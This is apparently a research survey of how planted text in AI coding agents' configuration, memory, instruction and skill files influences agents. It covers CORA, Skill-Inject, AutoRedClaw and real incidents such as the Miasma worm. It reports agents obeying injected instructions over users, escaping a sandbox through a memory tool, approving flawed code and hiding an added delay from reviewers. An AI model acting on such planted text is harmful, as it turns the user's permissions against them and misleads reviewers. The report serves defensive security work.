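A few packages with very many dependencies pull up the mean, which explains the gap between 11 and 66. A typical npm package probably brought in far fewer than the 79 packages in the 2019 study, while a typical application brought in more because it combines many packages. Arafat's mean of 84 is close to the older figure but does little to confirm it, because it comes from only 50 popular projects and includes development tools, which the older figure leaves out.

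Whether to include those tools depends on whose machine the auditor is checking. They run on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions and can change the application before anyone else receives it, but they don't normally run on the server that hosts the finished application.

Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to help write 44 Python modules that need only the standard library, mostly as replacements for popular libraries. The replacements removed 88 indirect dependencies, which belonged to 128 maintainer accounts. The 128 accounts are a total for the whole collection, so someone who installed one of the original libraries would trust fewer. The replacements also have writers, namely the developers and the models that helped them.

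*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) found that a set of 97 important Python packages had 1,001 maintainers, and that 23 of the packages had only one. These 23 are the easiest to trust by this report's measure, but nobody else is in place to fix a problem if the maintainer stops working on the package.

### From a possible path to an attack

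These audits show that excess writers are common and reappear after repairs. The audits provide much less evidence about how often anyone exploits the extra write access.

The PathAuditor tool logs a file access when an unprivileged user could replace part of the path. According to Google's *Detecting unsafe path access patterns with PathAuditor* (2019), its findings inevitably include false positives, and somebody has to examine each finding. For example, if a root process opens a file that a user controls, the danger depends on what the process does with the contents. Google reports that the tool was successful but does not say how many of its findings were real vulnerabilities.

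Some of the Unix audits came across intruders. Baldwin used U-Kuang on a machine after a break-in and found an extra device file that let the intruder write directly to the disk partition holding system programs. The intruder could therefore change any program on the partition, whatever its file permissions. U-Kuang didn't look for extra set-user-ID programs, which intruders often left behind, so it could have missed other ways back in.

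Farmer and Spafford received a few reports that vandals might have used COPS to find a way into a system. In one case the way in was a user's directory that anyone could write to, and in another it was a writable system directory. Both were easy to find without COPS.

On npm, attackers had used this kind of access at least twice by the time of the 2019 study. In 2018, one attacker took over the account of a maintainer of `eslint-scope`, a component of a popular tool for checking code, and published a version that tried to send users' files to a remote server. Another persuaded the maintainer of a package called `event-stream` to hand over publishing rights, then removed the original maintainer. At the end of the study period, 5,466 other packages depended on `event-stream`, directly or indirectly. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 packages with at least as many dependents, any of which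 could have been as useful to the attacker.

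## Experiments on what AI agents load and how they respond to planted text

To list the writers of an AI agent's context, an auditor has to know which files the harness loads, and vendors often don't publish this. The auditor also needs to know roughly how likely the model is to act on text planted in one of those files. Several research groups ran experiments on these questions in 2026.

Li and colleagues did the most thorough study of what AI agents load. They built a tool, CORA (Context Risk Analyzer), and ran it on 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw.

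### How CORA finds context sources

The 12 harnesses are written in three programming languages and have many loading rules, so CORA uses a language model to read the code. This analyst model finds where the program starts, where it finishes assembling the initial context, and where it sends requests to the agent's own model. The analyst model then lists every source whose text can reach those requests, along with each source's expected role and scope. If a file can load from two places with different scopes, CORA counts two sources.

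Since a language model can misread code or invent a source, CORA treats this list only as candidates. It changes the harness to record every request, then tests each candidate in an isolated environment. The analyst model writes a recipe for the test, such as which file to create and where. Ordinary software follows the recipe, puts a random string in the file, launches the harness and searches the recorded requests for the string. The analyst model never receives the string, so it can't fake a match.

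The string's position in the request shows the source's role. To find the scope, CORA launches the harness twice in a test project and once in another folder. If the string appears in the system part of both project requests but not in the request from the other folder, the source has the system role and project scope. If the string appears in all three requests, the source has user scope.

Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing the sources of Codex and Gemini CLI by hand and found 72. CORA found 66 of them and reported one source that didn't exist. The comparison can't reveal sources that both the researchers and CORA missed.

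### What the harnesses load

CORA found 463 candidates in the 12 harnesses and confirmed 282. It set aside 161 because they held fixed text that an attacker couldn't control or had room only for a short value. The researchers checked these exclusions and disagreed with five, including one about the language setting that Aider copies into its context. CORA couldn't set up a working test for the other 20 candidates.

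The number of confirmed sources ranged from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw, with an average of 23.5. Configuration files supplied the most:

| Kind of source | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 | 34.4% |
| Skills, tool connections, subagents and other add-ons | 79 | 28.0% |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 | 24.1% |
| Information about the environment, such as folder names and commit messages | 38 | 13.5% |

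An auditor who checked only files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md would therefore miss at least three quarters of the sources.

Of the 282 sources, 183 (64.9%) entered the context in the system role, 60 in the user role, 30 in the tool role and 9 in the assistant role. The system role was the most common in ten of the harnesses. By scope, 181 sources (64.2%) applied to one project, 74 to everything a user does and 27 to one session. At least 82 sources had both the system role and project scope, since $183+181-282=82$. People who can change a project's files may be able to use these sources to put text in the system role, which models learn to favour most.

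A skill description, like a project's instruction file, can have different roles in different products. Most of the harnesses give it the system role, but Claude Code gives it the user role. Roles can also vary within one product. Gemini CLI normally loads its instruction files in the system role but may use the user role for those it loads on demand. OpenClaw gives the system role to its long-term memory file and the user role to its daily notes.

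It isn't safe to rely on the published lists without testing the version in use. For example, Li and colleagues write that Qwen Code puts skill descriptions in the user role, but a table in their appendix lists them under the system role.

### Moving text from one source to another

CORA next looked for paths from one source to another with a higher role or a wider scope. It found 1,761 such paths, of which 940 raised only the role, 640 raised only the scope and 181 raised both.

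CORA tested each path in two rounds. In the first, it put a request in the lower source for the agent to write a particular instruction into the higher one. It then deleted the request but kept whatever the agent had written, so any effect in the second round had to come from what the agent wrote. In the second round, CORA relaunched the agent with an unrelated task, such as summarizing the project's structure, and recorded whether the new instruction had reached the higher source and whether the agent acted on it.

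| Model | Loaded from the higher source | Acted on | Acted on, as a share of loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,315 (75%) | 1,034 (59%) | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,284 (73%) | 1,028 (58%) | 80% |

Once the text was in the higher source, both models acted on it about four times in five. Across the 11 harnesses other than OpenClaw, the stronger model, GPT-5.5, acted on 74% of the loaded paths and GPT-5.4 mini on 80%. OpenClaw raised GPT-5.5's overall rate because it supplied more than a quarter of all the paths, and GPT-5.5 acted on 222 of the 225 that loaded there.

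GPT-5.5's rate among loaded paths ranged from 57% in Aider to 99% in OpenClaw, so the harness seems to matter more than the choice between these two models. However, each harness also has its own mix of sources, and some kinds of source may be more persuasive than others.

Li and colleagues also tried Claude Code and Gemini CLI with models from their own makers:

| Harness | Model | Loaded | Acted on | Acted on, as a share of loaded |
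|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (51 paths) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 31 | 86% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 45 | 38 | 84% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI (102 paths) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 65 | 72% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 65 | 79% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 65 | 64% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 101 | 73 | 72% |

In Claude Code, the stronger model from each company ignored a few instructions that the weaker one always followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the cheaper Flash once the text had loaded, but it let less text through in the first round.

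With GPT-5.5, 446 paths failed to load. Some of the higher sources, such as folder names, could hold a short random string but not a whole instruction. Others load only under conditions the planted text couldn't create, such as the user having installed a plug-in or turned on a feature. A model can also miss or refuse the request to copy the text. In another 281 cases, the text loaded but GPT-5.5 didn't act on it. The researchers attribute such failures to the model's safety training, its ability to follow instructions, the location of the text and the user's task.

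The planted actions were harmless, such as running a "hello world" script or adding a tag to the answer. A model has little reason to refuse these, so the 79% figure does not measure how often an agent would delete files or send out passwords. The instructions also came from a simple template, and a skilled attacker could write better ones, so Li and colleagues regard the confirmed paths as a minimum. The loading results are more informative than the compliance results because they show that the harnesses provide a route for planted text, whatever it says.

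### Attacks that the researchers built by hand

Li and colleagues also combined several weaknesses into five complete attacks with realistic aims. In one, Codex automatically reviewed changes to a project and could approve them. The researchers submitted a change with a serious security flaw. They also added an instruction file that took precedence over the project's own and excluded the flawed code from the review. Codex approved the change. When they submitted the same code without the extra file, Codex reported the flaw and asked for corrections.

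A model may recognise an attack and still not prevent it. In a test of Cline, the user warned the agent about malicious instructions, asked it to print any that it found, and gave it permission only to read and edit files. The model recognised the attack in a bug report and printed it as asked. But Cline's harness looks for tool calls in the model's ordinary text, so it treated part of the printed attack as a request to write files. The harness created a new instruction file and changed Cline's configuration to allow more actions without approval.

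The attack on Gemini CLI got past a sandbox that should have kept the agent's changes inside the project folder. The harness loaded an instruction file from deep inside the project, and the agent obeyed it by saving a note with its memory tool. That tool could write to the user's home directory despite the sandbox, so the note would load in every later project.

These demonstrations don't provide success rates, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

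### Text that spreads between agents

Zha and Wang tested whether planted text could spread from one agent to the next in three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. Using their own analysis tool to trace file reads to the model's input, they found 31 persistent files that the agents could write. Of these, 26 entered the user's part of the prompt and five entered the system prompt. CORA found more sources entering the system prompt than the user's part, but it examined coding agents as well as personal ones and counted many sources other than files.

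Each attack began with a single message from an account without special privileges and required no human action after that. The first agent saved a version of the text in a file that it checked regularly for pending work. At the next scheduled check, the harness loaded the file and the agent posted the text to a shared channel, where another agent read and saved it. The text reached three agents in a row in each framework and in a chain that crossed from one framework to another.

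Agents often summarize what they pass on, which can remove planted instructions. The researchers therefore used language models to search for wording that would survive summarizing. They report that this wording kept more of its purpose than ordinary text did, but they give no figures.

The experiments used only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models that were well behind the leading ones by 2026. Both complied 100% of the time, in single steps and in chains, though the results don't include the number of attempts. Zha and Wang conclude that the problem lies mainly in how the agents are built, but the experiments can't establish that without a resistant model for comparison. CORA's results with GPT-5.5 support part of the conclusion, since text persisted and reloaded there too, but CORA didn't test whether it spread between agents.

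### Harmful instructions in memory and instruction files

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with four models for harmful actions. It used a language model to generate simulated attacks and kept 330. In 150 of these, the agent started with clean files and came across malicious text in a web page or document. The attack succeeded if the text or a malicious skill ended up in the agent's persistent files. In another 150, the malicious text was already in those files, and the attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful action during an ordinary task. The last 30 took place within one session and didn't use persistent files.

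The table gives success rates for text that was already in place, for two of the models:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Nanobot | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| NemoClaw | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| SeClaw | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| Codex | 65.0% | not tested |
| Claude Code | not tested | 21.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 69% of cases in one harness and 12% in another. As with CORA, a model's success rate means little unless the reader knows which harness was used.

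On average across five harnesses and three models, text in AGENTS.md was the most likely to cause harm, at 50.9%. SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and limits, was the easiest file to corrupt, at 42.7%.

Li, Hu and colleagues kept an attack only if it had already worked against an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these rates don't represent typical attacks. About 46% of the generated attacks that began with the text already in place passed this filter, as did 20% of those that had to plant the text first.

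For a complete attack, somebody has to plant the text and the agent then has to act on it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks planted text in OpenClaw's AGENTS.md 70.0% of the time, and text already there caused harm 86.7% of the time. The figures for Claude Code's CLAUDE.md were 43.3% and 13.3%. If the two steps were independent, the chances of a complete attack would be

$$0.700\times0.867\approx0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.433\times0.133\approx0.06$$

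This comparison is rough because the two steps used different attacks and each rate comes from 30 cases. The 13.3% is four successes, which is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 30%. Still, the gap between the harnesses is too large to be chance alone.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to plant text in an agent's trusted files. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In these tests, outside content rarely caused an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. Text already in those files could influence the current session and later ones, but its success varied widely by model and by the attacker's goal.

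The disagreement between these results is smaller than it looks, because Gadgil and colleagues tested planted text only in an early exploration, *AutoRedClaw* kept only attacks that succeeded, and CORA's instructions were harmless. A first attempt to plant harmful text probably fails against a good model, but an attacker who can test many versions in private may find one that works.

For their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues created the files of a fictional software engineer and planted the text themselves. In some tests, the agent did one task, then an unrelated one during which it might tidy its files, then a third to show whether the planted text still had an effect. They paired each harmful goal with the file where it would look most natural. This makes the attacks realistic, but the success rates for different goals can't be compared because the file changed along with the goal.

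Some agents store memories in a collection that they search, so a planted memory has no effect until a search retrieves it. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction can plant a memory that changes later answers. One part of the planted text was meant to match future searches, and another was meant to influence the model. The experiments used harmless target answers.

### Harmful instructions in skills

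A skill consists of instructions, so a model can't reject part of it just because it is an instruction. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added harmful instructions to 23 skills and tested them on Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Some instructions were plainly destructive, while others, such as uploading a backup to an outside server, might be legitimate or a leak depending on the company.

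Without a policy to settle the question, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the ambiguous instructions. It isn't clear how many of these were mistakes, because a company might want the backup. The plainly destructive instructions are a better test, and agents still followed many of them:

| Model | Carried out |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
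| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |

The smallest of the three Claude models was the safest and the middle one was by far the least safe, so size doesn't explain the order. For most models, trying the instruction in five positions in the skill file raised the chance that at least one would work. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 39%, although this test used a different selection of instructions.

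Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script instead of plain text. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for destructive ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it first.

Malicious skills are easy to write. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) used six language models to write descriptions for malicious skills and tested them on Qwen Code and Gemini CLI. Descriptions from Llama-3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, were among the most effective. The study counted an attack as successful even if the agent only showed an intention to run the command, so its success rates may overstate the damage.

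### How the user's request changes the load set

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted code instead of instructions. They changed test files and build settings in copies of 20 real software projects, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks. An attack succeeded if the planted code sent a secret to a test server. Over 1,920 runs, the success rate depended strongly on what the user asked for:

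| Request | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The same test file was therefore about five times as dangerous when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. Running the tests was also the riskiest request in smaller trials with GPT-5.5, Claude Code, and another harness, OpenCode. An auditor who watches an agent do only one kind of job will underestimate its load set.

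Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues suggest in one place that the agent did less work, and in another that it explored the project more thoroughly and found the planted code. The explanations have opposite implications for users, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

In *Skill-Inject*, changing the user's request made no clear difference. The agent had usually loaded the whole skill by the time it reached the harmful instruction. The request can matter more with a poisoned test file, which does nothing until somebody runs it.

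### Whether a higher role makes text more dangerous

Zha and Wang found that models complied more with text in the user's part of the prompt than in the system prompt, though they gave no figures. This suggests that an auditor who ranks context sources by role should start with the user's part, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role because the files also differed in purpose. Those in the user's part included lists of pending tasks, which invite action wherever they appear, while those in the system prompt described things like the agent's identity and policies.

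*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) did isolate it, though with harmless writing rules instead of attacks. Five models wrote essays under the same rules, which appeared either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message changed compliance as follows:

| Model | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | up 6.6 percentage points |
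| Qwen 35B | up 5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear change |
| Qwen 27B | down 1.8 points |
| Gemini Flash | down 8.7 points |

Even two models from the same family moved in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which swapping the system and user labels often did not change a model's behaviour. They suggest that models treat text near the start of the input as system text, whatever its label.

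*Skill-Inject* provides some evidence for the opposite view. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, which the harness puts in the system prompt, the attack's average success rate across three models rose from 38.7% to 52.8%. These figures come from a table, and the accompanying text gives a smaller increase. With the extra sentence, the attacker's message also appeared twice, which may explain some of the effect.

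Role is therefore a poor guide to danger across products. For Nora's agent, ranking by role would rate her own team's commit messages as more dangerous than the skill from a publisher that nobody at the company has checked. Ranking sources by who can write them and what authority those writers would gain is more useful. An auditor who wants to add role to the ranking should first measure role's effect on the model and harness in use.

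### Attacks outside the trusted files

Models have become much better at resisting ordinary attacks in the content that tools return. *AutoRedClaw* reports that such attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two older benchmarks, though the same models often acted on text planted in OpenClaw's files.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 real attacks hidden in GitHub issues and proposed code changes. They replayed the attacks offline against five models, with each model acting as the targeted agent. Four models never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied 19% of the time.

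This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the four models would resist the same text in an instruction file. An agent is supposed to follow its instruction files, but it has good reason to distrust GitHub comments, which come from strangers. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so their writers couldn't adapt them to these models. The newest models in the experiments that did plant text in trusted files were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both older than the leading models at the end of 2026.

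## Surveys and incidents involving files that AI agents trust

In most of the experiments on planted text, researchers wrote to the agent's files themselves. In everyday use, the danger depends on who writes those files and whether any of the writers are hostile. Surveys of public projects partly show who the writers are, and audits of skill collections and reports of attacks provide some evidence of hostile writers.

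### Who writes instruction files

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars and had changed in the previous 90 days. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

Many of the writers are programs. Of the 106,279 recorded changes to these files, 24.5% were marked as an AI agent's work, and in 17.7% of the projects a marked change created the instructions. These figures are rough because some agents leave no mark, some projects forbid such marks, and a marked change may include text that a person wrote.

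In 93 projects, a development tool had inserted a block of text into the instruction file. The most common block came from Next.js, a framework for building websites, and contained a warning that the framework might differ from what the model had learned in training. The warning is useful, but it makes the developers of Next.js writers of those projects' instruction files, and a hostile package could insert text in the same way.

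Other writers are harder to trace. In 3.4% of the projects, at least one paragraph of the instructions also appeared word for word in files belonging to two or more other owners. The text may have come from one of those projects or from a common source.

The harness can also change which files it loads without anyone editing a file. Claude Code gained support for AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, and 2,566 of the projects had only that file. People who had written instructions for other agents could now influence Claude Code as well.

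Zarzycki didn't look for malicious instructions. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, came closer by searching for risky settings in 2,660 repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent file, such as skills and tool settings. They found at least one of three risks in 409 of them (15.4%):

| Risk | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a tool server from a package without fixing its version | 260 | 9.8% |
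| Has a skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Has settings that approve broad classes of commands | 67 | 2.5% |

About a quarter of the repositories that configured tool servers didn't pin the package version. In those projects, anyone who can publish the package's next release is a writer of the agent's tools, much like the npm maintainers whom Zimmermann and colleagues counted.

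Kapner and colleagues found the repositories largely through places where people advertise agent tools, so the 15.4% doesn't describe GitHub as a whole. It also doesn't measure harm, since a developer may have approved a broad class of commands deliberately. One of the researchers reviewed 743 of the study's judgments by hand and agreed with 93.3%, but with only 70.7% of the 157 that a language model had settled. The team also had to withdraw 62 findings because its scanner and the program that checked the scanner both handled a Claude Code permission rule incorrectly, so comparing their results hadn't revealed the error.

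A larger count from the vendor Codacy is less informative. *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* reports about 1,150 security problems in agent files but does not mention checking for false positives. Far more of its findings concern unclear wording than security.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates range from well under 1% to almost half, mainly because they count different things. Three research surveys cover most of that range: *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

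| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one security weakness | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 from one marketplace | A warning from at least one scanner | 19.3% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 that two scanners had flagged | Still suspicious after a check of the surrounding project | 0.52% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour that researchers confirmed | 0.16% |

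The 26.1% includes honest mistakes, because the method couldn't distinguish them from malice. *SkillProbe* (2026), which summarises the survey, reports that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a weakness. The survey had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, some perhaps because somebody had discovered that the skills were malicious.

Liu and colleagues used software to flag 4,287 skills with suspicious code or instructions, then ran each one in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. One of these skills was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A single publisher was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills, so there were far fewer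 attackers than malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The 0.16% is a minimum. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that sample is typical, the 4,130 include about 78 missed attacks, which would raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had stayed inactive during the 60-second test. If one in ten such skills among the 4,130 were malicious, the total would more than triple.

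Scanners that check only a skill's files produce many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. The researchers then used a language model to compare flagged skills with the projects around them. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming alone but makes sense in a project that manages passwords. After this comparison, only 15 of the 2,887 cases still looked suspicious.

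This check probably errs in the other direction, by missing malicious skills, because the model read only small parts of each project and an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 harmless, but a sample that small is consistent with a malicious share of up to about 15%.

Neither of the low figures covers ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Liu and colleagues collected their skills from two other registries, and Holzbauer and colleagues excluded ClawHub from the project check because its skills have no surrounding repository. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco, which makes a skill scanner, as having counted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. By March 2026 ClawHub had more than 18,000, so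 the same 800 would have been about 4% even if nobody had removed any.

Some marketplaces don't remove malicious skills as quickly as people publish them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found malicious skills that users could still install from live marketplaces. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a skill with instructions for agents to steal passwords and access keys. Security scanners failed to detect it for nearly two months.

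Some skills also have writers that a scan of the skill's contents would not reveal. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills hosted in seven GitHub repositories whose owners had given up their account names. Anyone could have registered those names and replaced the skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this.

Whoever claims an abandoned account name controls what later users load, as with an empty place on a search path. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports a similar problem with llms.txt, a file that websites provide to guide AI models. In August 2026, researchers found that llms.txt files on 120 domains referred to unclaimed names. Agents inside corporate networks installed the researchers' code.

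### One demonstration and five real cases

Documented attacks show that attackers have used a route, but a handful of cases is too few to show how often they use it. Many reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and the reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, describes a demonstration by the company's security team. The team built a malicious library, added it to a small test project, and asked Codex to change the greeting that the program prints. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file.

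Codex read the file and followed it instead of the user's request. It added a five-minute delay to the program and submitted the change with a description that didn't mention the delay. A comment in the code also kept the delay out of the automatic summary. The library had thus influenced both the project's source code and what reviewers were told about it.

The earliest real case came on 1 February 2026, when Levi found nine malicious skills from one publisher while auditing ClawHub. Users had downloaded them about 6,880 times. The publisher didn't need access to the users' machines, because an installed skill can use whatever authority the agent has. The download count shows exposure, but not how many agents loaded a skill or what the publisher obtained.

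In June 2026, a *worm* (a program that spreads copies of itself) called Miasma added agent settings to other people's projects. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of these projects. One commit, disguised as a routine update, added a hidden program and settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two code editors, Cursor and VS Code. The settings launched the program when a developer opened the project or started an agent there. The program searched for access keys to cloud services and other accounts, then copied them to public repositories the attackers had created. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

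One of the affected projects belonged to Microsoft. According to a threat analysis by Halting Problems, the attackers used a contributor's compromised account to make the change. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that 73 Microsoft repositories went offline within 105 seconds on 5 June. Fogel (2026) writes that the worm reached all 73, but Halting Problems describes the shutdown as GitHub's attempt to contain the spread, so some may not have been infected.

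In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the attack worked through hooks, so it didn't have to persuade a model. The security company Tenable found that the worm also searched developers' home directories for agent settings to alter. A developer who opened one infected project could therefore expose every later session. The same family of worms kept spreading, and *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) describes an August wave that infected 444 npm packages.

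A malicious package can also connect an agent to a hostile tool. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, a Russian news report from July, describes an npm worm called SANDWORM_MODE that added a fake tool server to the settings of Claude, Cursor and VS Code and stole developers' keys. The worm's operators thus became writers of those settings, and they could also put text into the context of later sessions through the fake server's tool descriptions.

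Settings can also redirect the model's traffic. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two files that sent Claude Code's requests to an unfamiliar company's server instead of Anthropic's. Whoever runs such a server can read the prompts and source code it receives and could alter the replies, so changing one address makes them a possible writer of everything the model appears to output. The two files don't prove there was an attack, because a user might have chosen the service for cheaper access.

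On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious npm package. The agent, Codex, would have run the install with the user's permissions, but Forever's monitoring blocked it before any code ran, so the attack did no known harm. The company couldn't determine who had written the file or how it had reached the folder.

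A week later, somebody put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on the marketplace for Cursor users. It stayed there for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The editor loaded the extension as code, so its writer gained the user's permissions without influencing the model. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had changed only one file. That file opened a remote connection to the user's computer and set itself up to survive a restart.

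The accounts differ on where the tampered copy came from. OpenSourceMalware analysed a copy from Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, and initially suspected a compromise of Anthropic's publishing process. Cursor later named only its own marketplace in its notice, and an Anthropic employee said the versions on Anthropic's official channels were safe. The analysis shows what the file could do, but not how many people installed it or whether the attacker used the access.

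Instruction files may also be under wider attack. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) relays a report by the security company JFrog of 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October. Like the other counts, this one includes only attacks that somebody looked for and found, and doesn't measure how common they are in public repositories in general.

### Whether the writer gains anything

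Vendors sometimes answer such reports by arguing that anyone who can write these files already controls the machine and so gains nothing. OpenAI made a narrower version of this argument after NVIDIA reported the problem in July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, concluded in August that it did not significantly increase the risk, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment because a malicious dependency can already run code.

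The argument can be tested with the formula for a writer's maximum gain, $A(p)\setminus A(w)$, which is the authority that the agent has and the writer lacks. In NVIDIA's demonstration, this gain is small because the library ran in the same environment as Codex and could write to the project's files. The library could even have caused the five-minute delay itself, because the finished program runs the library's code. OpenAI's reply is therefore mostly right about this case.

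It isn't completely right, because Codex could propose a change to the project's shared code, which the library probably couldn't do. Codex could do this even though the test settings gave it no internet access. If a reviewer accepted the change, the delay would remain after the developers removed the malicious library. The reviewer could spot the delay by reading the code, though NVIDIA told OpenAI that manual review has limits.

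The objection fails in the Downloads case if the file came from a web page. Forever Security showed that a page can save a file there without a click, as rulestack explains in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. An ordinary web page can't read the user's private files or run shell commands, but a coding agent in that folder may be able to do both. Whoever controls the page therefore lacks almost all of the agent's authority and could gain it through the file.

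About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads, and Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there. In the company's tests, Codex followed the instructions in similar files more than 90% of the time and Claude Code about half the time. The tests show that a web page could have written the real file, but how that file actually got there is unknown.

In the case of Miasma, the argument does not account for the difference between a shared project and the computers where people open it. An attacker with a stolen GitHub account may be able to change a repository without having access to any other contributor's computer. Once the attacker has added a hook, the harness runs the attacker's command on every computer where someone starts an agent in the project. What the attacker gains on each computer depends on that developer's permissions.

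Even a writer who already controls the machine can gain time. According to Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools*, Miasma's hook remains in the settings when a user removes Claude Code and installs it again, and it runs at the next session. The comparison should therefore use the authority that each party has when the agent reads the file:

$$G_{\max}(w,p)=A_{\text{read}}(p)\setminus A_{\text{read}}(w)$$

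On the day of the infection, the worm and the agent may have the same permissions, in which case the hook gives the attacker no additional ones. If the user then deletes the worm's running program but overlooks the hook, the attacker has no permissions left on the machine, but the next session can run the hook and restore them all.

### Who is responsible

Vendors have not applied the objection consistently. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also lists a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136. Forkast explains that an attacker could offer a harmless tool configuration, wait for the user to approve it, then replace it with a malicious one. The attacker could already write to the file before the approval, and the flaw gave the new contents permission to run.

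Vendors also rely on users to decide which projects to trust. SafeDep says most of the settings Miasma used take effect only after a one-time prompt, which developers tend to accept without reading. Fogel says several ran with no prompt. Both could be correct if some developers had trusted the project before the worm changed it.

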